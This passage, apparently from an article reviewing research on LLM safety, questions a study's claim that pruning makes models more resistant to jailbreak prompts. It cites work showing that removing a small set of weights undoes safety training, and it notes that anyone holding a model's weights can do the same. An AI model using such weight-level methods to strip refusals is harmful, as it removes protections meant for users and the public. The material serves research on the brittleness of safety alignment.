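| 10% | 5 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 30% | 0 |
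| 40% | 4 |

They call the result at 30% sparsity statistically significant, with p = 0.03. A two-sided Fisher's exact test on the same counts gives p ≈ 0.09, and 30% was only one of four sparsities compared with the unpruned model. It was also the level at which the model had become less safe against the jailbreak prompts.

Hasan and colleagues suggest that pruning makes the model focus more on the harmful task and less on the story around it. The pruned models did nearly as well as the unpruned ones on most standard benchmarks, so they had not simply stopped understanding the requests. But accuracy on school maths problems fell from 19.7% to 18.2% at 20% sparsity and to 15.5% at 30%.

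In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, however, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that removing a small set of weights can undo a model's safety training. The two findings are compatible because the researchers chose which weights to remove differently. At low sparsity, Wanda may leave most of the weights behind refusals in place, whereas Wei and colleagues looked for those weights. Anyone who can download a model can do the same, so even if moderate pruning makes refusals slightly more common, it offers no protection against an attacker who can edit the weights.
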